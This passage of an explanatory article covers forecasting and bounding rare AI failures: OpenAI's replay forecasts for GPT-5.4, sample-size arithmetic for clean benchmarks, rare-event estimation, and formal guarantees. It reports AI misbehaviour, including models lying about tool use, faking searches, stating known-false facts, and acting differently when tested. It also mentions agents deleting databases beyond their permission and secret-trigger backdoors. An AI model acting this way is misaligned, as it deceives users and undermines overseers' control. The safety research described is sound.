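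Part of that lead comes from how the team scored ties. Challenging Prompts found no extremist content from any of the models, so it predicted no change in the three extremism cases, and the team counted each as a mistake. Without those cases, the score is nine out of ten against seven. Arguably the ties should count, since a test that never produces a failure can't show whether failures are becoming more common.

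For GPT-5.4, the team registered its hypotheses publicly in advance. The main one was that the simulation would forecast rates better than simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 had. To score a forecast p for a category in which K of N real replies misbehaved, they used

loss = −[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

which is lower the more probable the forecast made the actual result. The hypothesis failed. The simulation had a lower loss in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was no lower (p = 0.66).

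| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Stating facts it had reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

The simulation did best on lying about tools, where it predicted a threefold rise that the no-change forecast missed. It did worst on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall, but the actual rate was 21 times the forecast.

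A few common categories largely determine the average. Without the false-facts category, the simulation would have beaten the no-change forecast, and without lying about tools it would have lost by much more. Williams and colleagues note that the simulation did better where rates changed at least 1.5-fold, with the smaller error in eight of those 11 categories, against three of the other nine. This is a fair description of its strengths, but a developer can't use it before release, when nobody knows which rates will change.

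The paper also reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and actual rates across three releases. Some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, so almost any sensible forecast would correlate well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the paper's category figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

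The team registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They improved the simulation after the launch and registered a second set on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The second set is still a fair test, since nobody could have fitted it to the results. But the first set did not significantly beat either the no-change forecast or Challenging Prompts. The final result against Challenging Prompts (p = 0.047) includes corrections made after the outcomes were known, and the team says this result should not count as confirmation.

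The largest errors came mostly from the artificial set-up of the tests. To separate this from the effect of changed inputs, the team had GPT-5.4 reply both to GPT-5.2's old conversations and to its own real ones. The difference between those two rates shows the effect of changed inputs, and any remaining difference from GPT-5.4's actual rate must come from the set-up. With a perfect copy of the production environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. OpenAI says it has since fixed what it suspects was the main fault.

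### Tools, public data and rare events

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model uses tools. If an unreleased agent sends a delete command to a live server, the test does real damage. If nothing answers the command, the agent may notice that the server is not real. To address both problems, OpenAI has another model simulate the tools' responses. OpenAI tried this on about 120,000 of its own staff's Codex sessions. The simulating model received the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

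To judge the realism, a model based on GPT-5.4 compared a real continuation with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this help and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, GPT-5.4 also wrote the simulated responses, so the judge may have shared the simulator's blind spots. A stronger model could still spot inconsistencies, and OpenAI expects that environments that fooled one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

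Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's conversations, so the team repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public set of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts for three models based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is useful to an outsider with no other source, but not accurate enough to tell which of two similar models would do better.

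Williams and colleagues also list limits that better engineering would not remove. The graders often rely on the model's written reasoning to recognise deception, and future models may reason less openly. People's use of a model changes with the seasons, the news and new features, and old conversations contain no examples of what users will do with a tool that doesn't exist yet. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. The team suggests oversampling risky conversations and correcting for this afterwards, but that works only if the old conversations include the kind that triggers the failure.

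### What past behaviour implies about a changed environment

In Kaur's counterexample, an agent can do anything in contexts that the tests missed. An agent with stable aims and beliefs would behave more regularly, so its past choices should help predict its future ones. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how much they help in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*.

We assume that the agent behaves as if it had a model of how the world works and chose the action with the best expected result under that model. We also assume that the model is right about what each action leads to in the environment where we watched the agent. We see the circumstances, the actions and the results, but not the model. We can rule out an action in a new environment if it would be the wrong choice under every model that fits what we saw.

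The main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Among the 40% of patients who have a certain blood pressure, A works for half and B works for all. The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take another drug, which gives everyone that blood pressure. The records show how well each treatment works for the 40% who already had that blood pressure, but they can't show how well it would work for the other 60% once the drug had changed theirs.

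| | Known successes | Known failures | Unknown | Success rate on the second drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 20% | 20% | 60% | 20% to 80% |
| Treatment B | 40% | 0% | 60% | 40% to 100% |

The ranges of possible success rates for A and B overlap. One model that fits all the records gives B an 80% success rate and A 20%, and another gives B 40% and A 80%. An observer can't tell which model the AI has learned, so they can't rule out either treatment, even though B was clearly the better choice before the change.

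Observers can make the prediction when the new condition was common in the old environment. If 90% of patients in the old environment had that blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, B would work for at least 90% of all patients and A for at most 55%, so the AI would have to choose B. The paper's first theorem gives the exact condition under which observers can rule out an action this way.

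If the agent learns that something has changed, but neither it nor the observers know how, no amount of past behaviour rules out any action. Weaker assumptions also widen the ranges. In the example, the range for B's advantage over A on the second drug grows from between −40 and +80 percentage points to roughly −55 to +88 if the AI's model may be slightly wrong about the old environment. Today's language models may not have the consistent aims assumed here, in which case observers can infer even less from behaviour alone.

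A forecast can be accurate even if these limits mean that behaviour can't prove it. OpenAI's replayed conversations gave usable estimates for many categories because people's requests changed little between releases. Bellot and colleagues also show that watching an agent in several environments where experimenters have changed some of the relevant conditions gives tighter limits than watching it in one. For the database agent, testers would learn more by placing a powerful token within its reach than by collecting more sessions without one.

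## What a record without failures proves

Suppose a company's tests match real use perfectly. The company runs its database agent in 3,000 sessions, chosen at random from the work customers will give it, and the agent never deletes a database without permission. The company can then put an upper limit on the rate of unauthorized deletions, which is a probabilistic guarantee, but it can't conclude that the rate is zero. The limit gets tighter as the number of sessions without such a deletion grows.

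### The rule of three

If the agent deletes the database with probability p in each session, and the sessions are independent, the chance of n sessions without a deletion is (1 − p)^n. A high p makes a clean record hard to explain as luck. Statisticians usually rule out any p that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time, so the largest p they can't rule out satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

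Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, n sessions without a failure give an upper limit on the failure rate of about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 3,000 sessions, that is about 0.1%. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n. A single failure, such as a deletion, would raise the 95% limit only to about 4.7/n, or 0.16% for 3,000 sessions.

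The limit is an upper bound on the rate, not an estimate of it. For the invented agent that deletes 50 databases per million sessions, a clean trial of 1,000 sessions gives a limit of 3,000 per million, which is correct but 60 times the true rate. An agent that could never delete anything would get the same limit from the same trial.

"95% confidence" means that if p were above the limit, the test would finish without a failure less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that p has a 95% chance of being below the limit, because giving a probability for p itself requires some belief about p from before the test.

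### A million tests, a billion uses

If an agent fails once in a million uses, there is about a 90% chance that 100,000 tests will all succeed, yet a billion uses will produce about 1,000 failures. This is consistent with the rule of three, which gives a 95% upper limit on the failure rate. After 100,000 tests without a failure, that limit is 3 in 100,000, or 30,000 failures in a billion uses.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. To show with 95% confidence that a billion uses would cause at most one failure on average, a developer would need three billion tests without a failure. An average of one failure still leaves a 63% chance of at least one. If a single failure would be intolerable, the developer would need about 58 tests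 without a failure for every future use to show, with the same confidence, a 95% chance of none.

### Aircraft and cars

Reliability engineers faced this problem long before language models. In civil aviation, the usual target for a failure that could bring down an airliner is at most one per billion hours of flight, or 10^−9 per hour. The rule of three applies to hours as well as sessions, so demonstrating the target with 95% confidence takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would cut this to 342 years. Fixing a bug would then create a different program, so engineers would have to restart the count unless they could show that the fix had done no harm.

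In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993), at NASA, examined two possible ways round this. One was to extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers remove bugs, but they found that these "reliability growth" models still need far too much testing. The other was to have separate teams write several versions of a program, in the hope that the versions would not fail together.

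Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours, which easily meets the target. But if 1% of each version's failures coincide with the other's, both fail once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't justify the assumption of independence at such low rates. Joint failures are so rare that counting them would take as much testing as the method was supposed to save. Independence is also doubtful when one language model checks another's commands, because both may misread an instruction in the same way.

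Bev Littlewood, who studied software reliability for decades, described the level that anyone can justify scientifically as "relatively modest" in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*. However, Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not all, and that those who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

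*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) applies the same arithmetic to self-driving cars. Road accidents in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that they are no deadlier, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same fleet would need only 3.9 million miles without an injury, or about two months, to show that its injury rate is no worse. A fleet's record can therefore be good evidence about injuries long before it is good evidence about deaths.

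### What earlier evidence adds

Developers usually have some evidence before a test starts, such as records from an earlier version or reasons to think that the agent's credentials make a deletion impossible. Bayesian statistics combines this evidence with the test results.

The simplest starting point is to treat every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n clean sessions, the probability that the next m will also be clean is then

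(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 3,000 sessions without a failure, the chance that the next 3,000 will also be free of failures is 50%, and the chance for the next million is 0.3%. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the equivalent result for operating time. If someone has watched a system run for a year without failing and has no other evidence, they should give it an even chance of running for another year without failing.

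This starting point is pessimistic, because it gives an agent that fails in most sessions the same probability as one that fails in hardly any. Suppose instead that engineers have restricted the agent's credentials. The company is 90% sure that deletion is now impossible, and thinks that if it is still possible, it happens in 0.1% of sessions. The 3,000 clean sessions reduce the probability that deletion is still possible from 10% to about 0.5%. If the assumed rate were one in a million sessions, they would reduce it only to 9.97%.

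A run of n clean sessions is evidence against failure rates of about 1/n or more, but it hardly affects beliefs about much lower rates. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that feasible testing could not make anyone confident of a failure rate of 10^−9 unless they were nearly that confident before testing. The case for such a low rate then depends on how good the earlier evidence was. For example, a million clean sessions with the agent's previous version would greatly lower the upper limit on the failure rate if the new version behaved like the old one, but would be irrelevant otherwise. 3,000 sessions with the new version are too few to show whether the two versions behave alike when the failure is rare.

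### What a clean benchmark is worth

Kaur applies this arithmetic to AI safety benchmarks in a single-author preprint. Kaur calls the mathematics elementary and traces the underlying bound to a 1983 medical article. The preprint is useful because it works out what benchmarks of realistic size can establish.

Kaur compares two hypotheses. Under elevated risk, the model produces harmful output at rate p, and under acceptable risk at a lower rate r × p. The examples use r = 0.5, so the acceptable rate is half the elevated one. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is how probable that result is under elevated risk, divided by how probable it is under acceptable risk:

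Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n

We multiply the odds of elevated risk by the likelihood ratio Λ, so if Λ is near 1, the test provides almost no evidence. Suppose a system has no failures on the 520 prompts of the benchmark AdvBench. If the failure rate would be 0.1% with elevated risk and 0.05% without it, Λ is 0.77, which lowers a 50% probability of elevated risk to about 44%. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, Λ is 0.07, and the probability falls to about 7%.

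The paper's other standard is false certification. The chance that a model with an unacceptable failure rate p passes n tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. For AdvBench and a failure rate of 0.1%, this is 59%. The share of passing models that are unsafe is a different number. If one model in ten had that failure rate and the others never failed, the share would be only about 6%.

| Clean prompts needed, by the elevated rate | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
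|---|---|---|---|---|
| To halve the odds of elevated risk | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| To keep false certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| To cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| To cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The eight public test suites that Kaur examined have between 250 and 2,100 prompts. Most are large enough to support useful claims about harms that occur once in 100 answers, but all are far too small for harms that occur once in 10,000. The bottom row suits a regulator who starts from even odds and thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a release unnecessarily. Comparing two models takes more data than putting an upper limit on one model's rate of harm. An evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%.

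The sample sizes also depend on r. If the acceptable model never failed, the likelihood-ratio rows would need about half as many prompts, and a single failure would rule out the hypothesis that the model is acceptable.

Kaur also works out when a clean result is stronger evidence than one observed failure. The two are equally strong at a rate of about

ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r))

In a test of 520 prompts where the normal failure rate is half the elevated rate (r = 0.5), a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure if the elevated rate is above 0.13%, and weaker evidence if it is below. At an elevated rate of 0.2%, for instance, a clean result divides the odds of elevated risk by 1.7, while one failure multiplies them by only 1.2.

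A clean result is stronger evidence of safety than one failure is of risk only when the riskier model's failure rate is between 0.13% and 0.27%. Kaur's main example uses a failure rate of 1%, where a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure. But at that rate we would expect about five failures in 520 prompts from the riskier model and two or three from the safer one, so a single failure is also evidence of safety. Kaur notes this reversal, which happens above 0.27%.

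### Repeated prompts and better tests

These calculations assume independent trials, but the authors of benchmarks often write many prompts from one template. If a model refuses one of them, it will probably refuse the others. A standard correction divides n by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ (rho) measures how similar their results are. With 25 prompts in a family and ρ = 0.1, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. The upper limit after a clean result rises from about 0.6% to about 2%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends a model of the correlation itself for exact limits.

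Developers seldom publish the information readers need to make the correction. In 2023, Anthropic reported that Claude 2 had given a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 test prompts. It had sampled five responses to each prompt but didn't say how many of the 1,640 were harmful, so the share could have been anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%. Kaur reviewed nine disclosures from leading developers and found only one result that gave exact counts of both harmful cases and total cases. None of the disclosures described how strongly the prompts were correlated.

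A test that separates safe from unsafe models provides more evidence than a larger test that doesn't. Let q₁ be the chance that a test brings out the harm in an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it does so in an acceptable one. If n independent tests find nothing, the likelihood ratio is

[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n

In Kaur's invented example, a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One unsuccessful campaign therefore cuts the odds that a model is unsafe ninefold. Doing the same with ordinary benchmark prompts would take about 4,400 of them without a failure, if unsafe models fail on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable models on 0.05%. If the campaign succeeded against 90% of both kinds of model, an unsuccessful one would provide no evidence. Each campaign counts as one trial, even if it contains 100 prompts, because the tester chooses each prompt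 based on earlier answers.

If testers staged ten sessions of the kind in which the invented database agent deletes the database half the time, the agent would have about a 0.1% chance of getting through all ten without a deletion. It would take about 139,000 random sessions to get equally strong evidence. But staged sessions test only for triggers that somebody has thought of, while random sessions include unknown triggers as often as they come up. Testers also need a positive control to measure q₁.

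### Extrapolating to larger numbers of queries

A record of passes and failures doesn't show how likely each outcome was. A model that refused a request might have had a one in a billion chance of complying, or a one in ten chance. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, use these probabilities to forecast failures that have not yet occurred. They call the probability that a query produces the behaviour the query's elicitation probability, which is P(B|c) with the query as the context c.

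The forecast concerns the most dangerous queries. Let p_n be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds, which is roughly what we would expect from the worst of n queries. The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern. If S(ψ) is the share of queries with a score above ψ, then for high scores

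ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative. The team fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. For the score ψ_n that one query in n exceeds, S is 1/n, so −ln n = aψ_n + b. Therefore

ψ_n = −(ln n + b) / a

and

p_n = exp(−exp(−ψ_n))

The paper prints the formula for ψ_n with the sign of b reversed, but this version follows from its own earlier line.

In practice, the logarithm of p_n shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, and if the pattern continues, it will be −2.67 for one query in 10,000 and −1.78 for one in 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries, which would very probably show no failure, could then be used to predict that the worst of 100,000 queries will elicit a failure about 1.7% of the time.

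To check the method, the team generated 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000, mainly for Claude models from 2024. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 requests were used to forecast the worst of 90,000. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method, fitting a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

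Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful answer, because a model can compute that without generating any text. The risk also includes every other wording of the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, the team sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

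The line depends on only ten queries, so an unlucky sample can shift it a long way. The test may also be too small to reach the part of the tail where the pattern holds. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same source, and they did not check forecasts for deployments more than 1,000 times the size of the test. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but that is an extrapolation.

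A failure with an abrupt trigger is even harder to forecast. If the database agent deletes nothing unless it finds a token, a test without tokens provides no rising tail to extrapolate, and the forecast misses the danger completely.

### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

The forecasts need accurate elicitation probabilities, and sampling thousands of answers to every query takes a lot of computing. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, then sample from that version and correct for the change:

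estimated probability = the average of h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 if not, p(x) is the probability that the original model gives x, and q(x) is the probability that the unsafe version does. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a harmful answer, that answer counts as one thousandth. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the results of ordinary sampling.

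The team also asked small open models 313 harmful questions 10,000 times each. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it answered once with its most likely words, and gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them in 10,000 random samples per question. Another language model judged the answers, and even rare mistakes by the judge could inflate the 74% figure. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer in 63% of batches of 10,000 harmless answers. Such mistakes probably don't explain most of the result, because the same judge flagged answers to only 18% of the questions for another model, Olmo-3-7B.

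Small changes in wording greatly changed the chance of a harmful answer. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the model Phi-4 had less than a one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer, but the chance rose to 19% for the worst of 25 rewordings. The probability measured for one wording is therefore a poor guide to what users will see when they ask the same thing in their own words.

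Angell and colleagues then used estimates from 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, with good results. But they appear to have split the rewordings at random, so both groups would contain versions of the same questions. Predicting the risk from new questions would probably be harder. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and the team tested it only on single questions to models that don't reason before answering.

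In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) asked how often a model would rank a given token as the most likely next one when its inputs were drawn at random from a fixed source, such as strings of English words. The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton measured them with about 4.3 billion runs of very small models, then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

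One approach was importance sampling, which here means searching for inputs that produce the token. The other estimated the probability from the model's internal activity without finding such an input. Its main method splits each recorded internal state into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 recorded states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best.

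Wu and Hilton remain interested in the approach that came second, because a search for inputs that produce a rare output can fail even when the output's probability is easy to estimate. Their example is a cryptographic hash function, which turns any input into a scrambled string of fixed length. Finding an input that produces a particular string is practically impossible, but the probability of getting that string is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. A model that misbehaved only when its input contained a secret signal might be similar, since testers might never guess the signal.

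Later work has made the ranking of the methods less clear. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Without that adjustment, importance sampling often estimates the probability of the rarest tokens as zero, while recombining internal states tends to overestimate.

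Their own method breaks one rare event into a chain of likelier ones. A one-in-a-billion event can be split into nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. At each step, the method keeps the simulated internal states that come closest to producing the token and varies them to get new ones. When the scoring treated overestimates and underestimates alike, this method did best on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. When underestimates counted for much more, recombination did best because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu suggest that this bias may be preferable in an audit of catastrophic risks, although a method that usually overestimates does not guarantee an upper limit.

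These experiments cover only single tokens from models with at most four layers. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) extend rare-event methods to whole passages of text. They estimate how often a model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read. They chose a model with only 8 million parameters so that they could generate millions of samples. They expect that applying such methods to commercial models will take wide collaboration between experts in several fields.

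## What a guarantee consists of, and whether AI can have one

Even a good estimate of a rare failure can miss a trigger that no test included. To rule out deletions in sessions nobody has run, a company needs an argument that covers a whole set of cases at once. Such a guarantee has four parts. The specification states exactly what must hold, and the operating assumptions state the conditions under which it must hold. A proof or a bound shows that the system, as described, meets the specification whenever the assumptions are true. The fourth part is evidence that the system in use is the one analysed.

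### Making "never deletes data" exact

Nobody can prove that an agent "never deletes data" until someone has settled what counts as data, what counts as deleting it, and who may give permission. Let K₀ be the set of customer records in the production database when a session starts, each taken together with its contents, and let K_t be the same set at a later time t. A first exact version is:

for every record r in K₀ and every time t in the session, r is in K_t, or the owner approved the removal of r before t

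Because a record includes its contents, overwriting a booking with blanks counts as removing it, and so does deleting the volume that holds it. PocketOS's rule against destructive git commands didn't cover deleting the volume. Counting overwriting as removal also means the agent can't correct a customer's phone number without approval. A company would probably allow changes if the old version went into an archive, but it would then have to specify what may happen to the archive.

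The exact version still leaves out a lot. An agent could delete bookings that customers made during the session and still satisfy it, because those bookings were not in K₀. It could also schedule a deletion for one minute after the session ends, destroy the only key to an encrypted database, or send a copy of every record to a stranger. It could get the owner's approval by describing production as staging. An agent that did no work at all would also satisfy it.

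People can close each gap in the specification with another clause once they have thought of it, but the proof does not show when a clause is missing. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) adds that a stand-in for what people want may work well in normal situations and fail once a system optimises for it. An agent that plans well and is told to cut storage costs may find savings that the specification should have forbidden but didn't.

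### Assumptions, and the right system

Suppose the company proves the requirement for an agent whose only credential opens the staging copy. The proof assumes that the server enforces its permissions, that staging is separate from production, and that the agent can't reach any other credential. The last assumption would have been false at PocketOS, where the agent could reach a stray token. Crane had created that token to manage web domains, so he could have approved the assumption in good faith.

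The proof must also be about the system that is running. Outsiders need good reason to trust that it is, as Nora Ammann notes in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the thesis of a programme she directs at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). If a developer's session switches to another model partway through, a sound proof about the first model may not apply to the second.

One remedy is remote attestation, in which a computer's hardware signs a fingerprint of the software it has loaded, and outsiders compare the fingerprint with that of the version they checked. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) uses attestation to let two parties check the program that will control an agent's actions before they sign a contract. Attestation shows which program is running, but not whether it is correct.

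### Kinds of guarantee

| Kind | Example | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | In no permitted session does the agent remove a record without approval | Deletions outside the permitted sessions |
| Probabilistic, in each context | In every permitted context, the chance of such a removal is at most one in a million | Up to about one such session in a million, whatever the mix of contexts |
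| Probabilistic, on average | Over the expected mix of sessions, at most one in a million includes such a removal | A very rare context in which the agent always deletes |

An example of a conditional guarantee is "if the server enforces its permissions, the agent removes nothing without approval". Every guarantee in the table is conditional, whether or not anyone writes the conditions down. A guarantee about an average also requires the mix of sessions to stay as expected, so it can stop holding when the company gains a new type of customer, even if the agent hasn't changed.

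A failure probability is also different from the confidence with which somebody knows it. Suppose a company is 99% sure that its agent deletes records in at most one session in a million. The other 1% covers mistakes in the argument, such as a false assumption, and in that case the agent would delete records in one session in a thousand. The company should then put the chance of a deletion in any given session at up to

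0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

This is eleven times the advertised limit, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. Improving the proof until the limit was zero would lower the total by only about 9%. Halving the doubt about the argument would lower it by about 45%. (Confidence here is a degree of belief, unlike the 95% in the rule of three.)

### Guaranteed safe AI

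Dalrymple and colleagues want to give powerful AI systems guarantees of this kind. They argue that developers of AI systems as dangerous as aircraft or nuclear plants should have to show that the systems are safe, and that testing isn't enough to show this. An attacker may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs, and a system might behave differently once it detects a test. Their alternative has three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which describes the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which certifies that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

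*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* identifies Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the two most substantive critiques of this plan.

Without a **world model**, a verifier can check only how outputs relate to inputs. It can check that an agent sends no delete command, but to check an outcome, such as whether the customers' records survive, it needs a model of what each command does. Where nobody can put a probability on something, such as how a person will react, Dalrymple and colleagues would have the model list every possible reaction and require the plan to be safe under each one. Such a model, which specialists call a sound over-approximation, may include more than could really happen, as long as it leaves out nothing that could.

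Dickson objects that the most worrying threats are too complex to model. One of the paper's examples is a DNA synthesiser with a proven limit on the risk that a sequence has harmful applications. Dickson argues that predicting precisely what a new virus would do to people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, whereas a body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that proposals of this sort would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

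Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model needs only as much detail as the specification requires, and that it can represent its own uncertainty. A synthesiser could therefore do without a precise simulation by refusing anything that can't be shown to be safe under a cautious model. But one commenter under the reply to the critiques calls it "risible" to claim that such over-approximations can be both sound and informative, and in another comment there, someone asks how anyone would construct one for human psychology. If the model allows for any reaction to any message, every message might lead to harm and the verifier has to block them all. This seems a serious problem for a system whose job is talking to people, but much less of one for the database agent, because the requirement concerns records, and a server accepts a limited set of commands whose effects its engineers can describe.

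A second reply is that an AI dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. But an attacker's model has to be right only for the one plan the attacker follows, while a verifier's has to be right for every action it approves. People may also be unable to read the AI's model.

**The specification.** Dalrymple and colleagues concede that "never give harmful advice" is very hard to write formally. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, and prohibiting only advice that the system believes to be harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. They suggest starting with narrower properties, for example by proving that a synthesiser can't make any pathogen on a given list. That is much easier to check than "nothing harmful", but the guarantee doesn't cover dangerous sequences that aren't on the list.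 They also point out that a whole system can be easier to specify than its parts. For example, engineers can define a collision even though nobody can write down exactly what makes an image a picture of a pedestrian.

The paper ranks verifiers from ad hoc testing up to proofs that a person can read. An intermediate level offers an asymptotic guarantee: the check would cover every input if it ran forever. Because this doesn't limit the risk of failure at any particular time, the paper also calls for either a known measure of what the check has not yet covered or a sound upper bound on the probability of failure.

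Proofs have taken a lot of work. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for research proposals, it took about 27 person-years to verify the 9,300 lines of seL4, the core of an operating system. AI may change this, because a small program can check a proof regardless of who or what found it. On a benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications, the call reports, ordinary language models produced verified programs for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, but for only 27% of those in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs. Critics dispute this part of the plan least. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software, though he denies that it can replace other work on AI safety.

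Dickson also complains that supporters promise failure rates of zero. Martinez Suñe, a verification researcher who now works at ARIA, answers that the 2024 paper allows specifications that include probabilities of harm and doesn't depend on a zero rate. He is right about that paper, but Dickson was also quoting an earlier one. In it, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, say that an AI can't do what is provably impossible "no matter how superintelligent" it is.

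### Rice's theorem

One argument that guarantees for AI are impossible in principle starts from a theorem Henry Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

The database example shows why. For any program P that can't touch the database, we can write a program Q that runs P to the end and then deletes all the data. Q deletes the data exactly when P finishes, so a procedure that could always tell whether a program deletes data could also always tell whether a program finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

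Rice's theorem is about all programs, and it's still possible to prove things about a particular one. A company can also use a checker that sometimes returns "don't know" and run only the programs that pass. The checker will reject some harmless programs, but programmers can write theirs so that the proof is easy. The theorem doesn't apply to a single step of a language model. A fixed network with a limited input and finite precision has finitely many inputs and always finishes its calculation, so trying every input would settle any question about its output. But there are too many inputs to try, as there were for Dijkstra's multiplier.

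The theorem matters again when an agent writes and runs its own programs, since those could be anything. Ciliberto and colleagues require the agent to supply a proof with each action, which removes the need for a procedure that works for every program.

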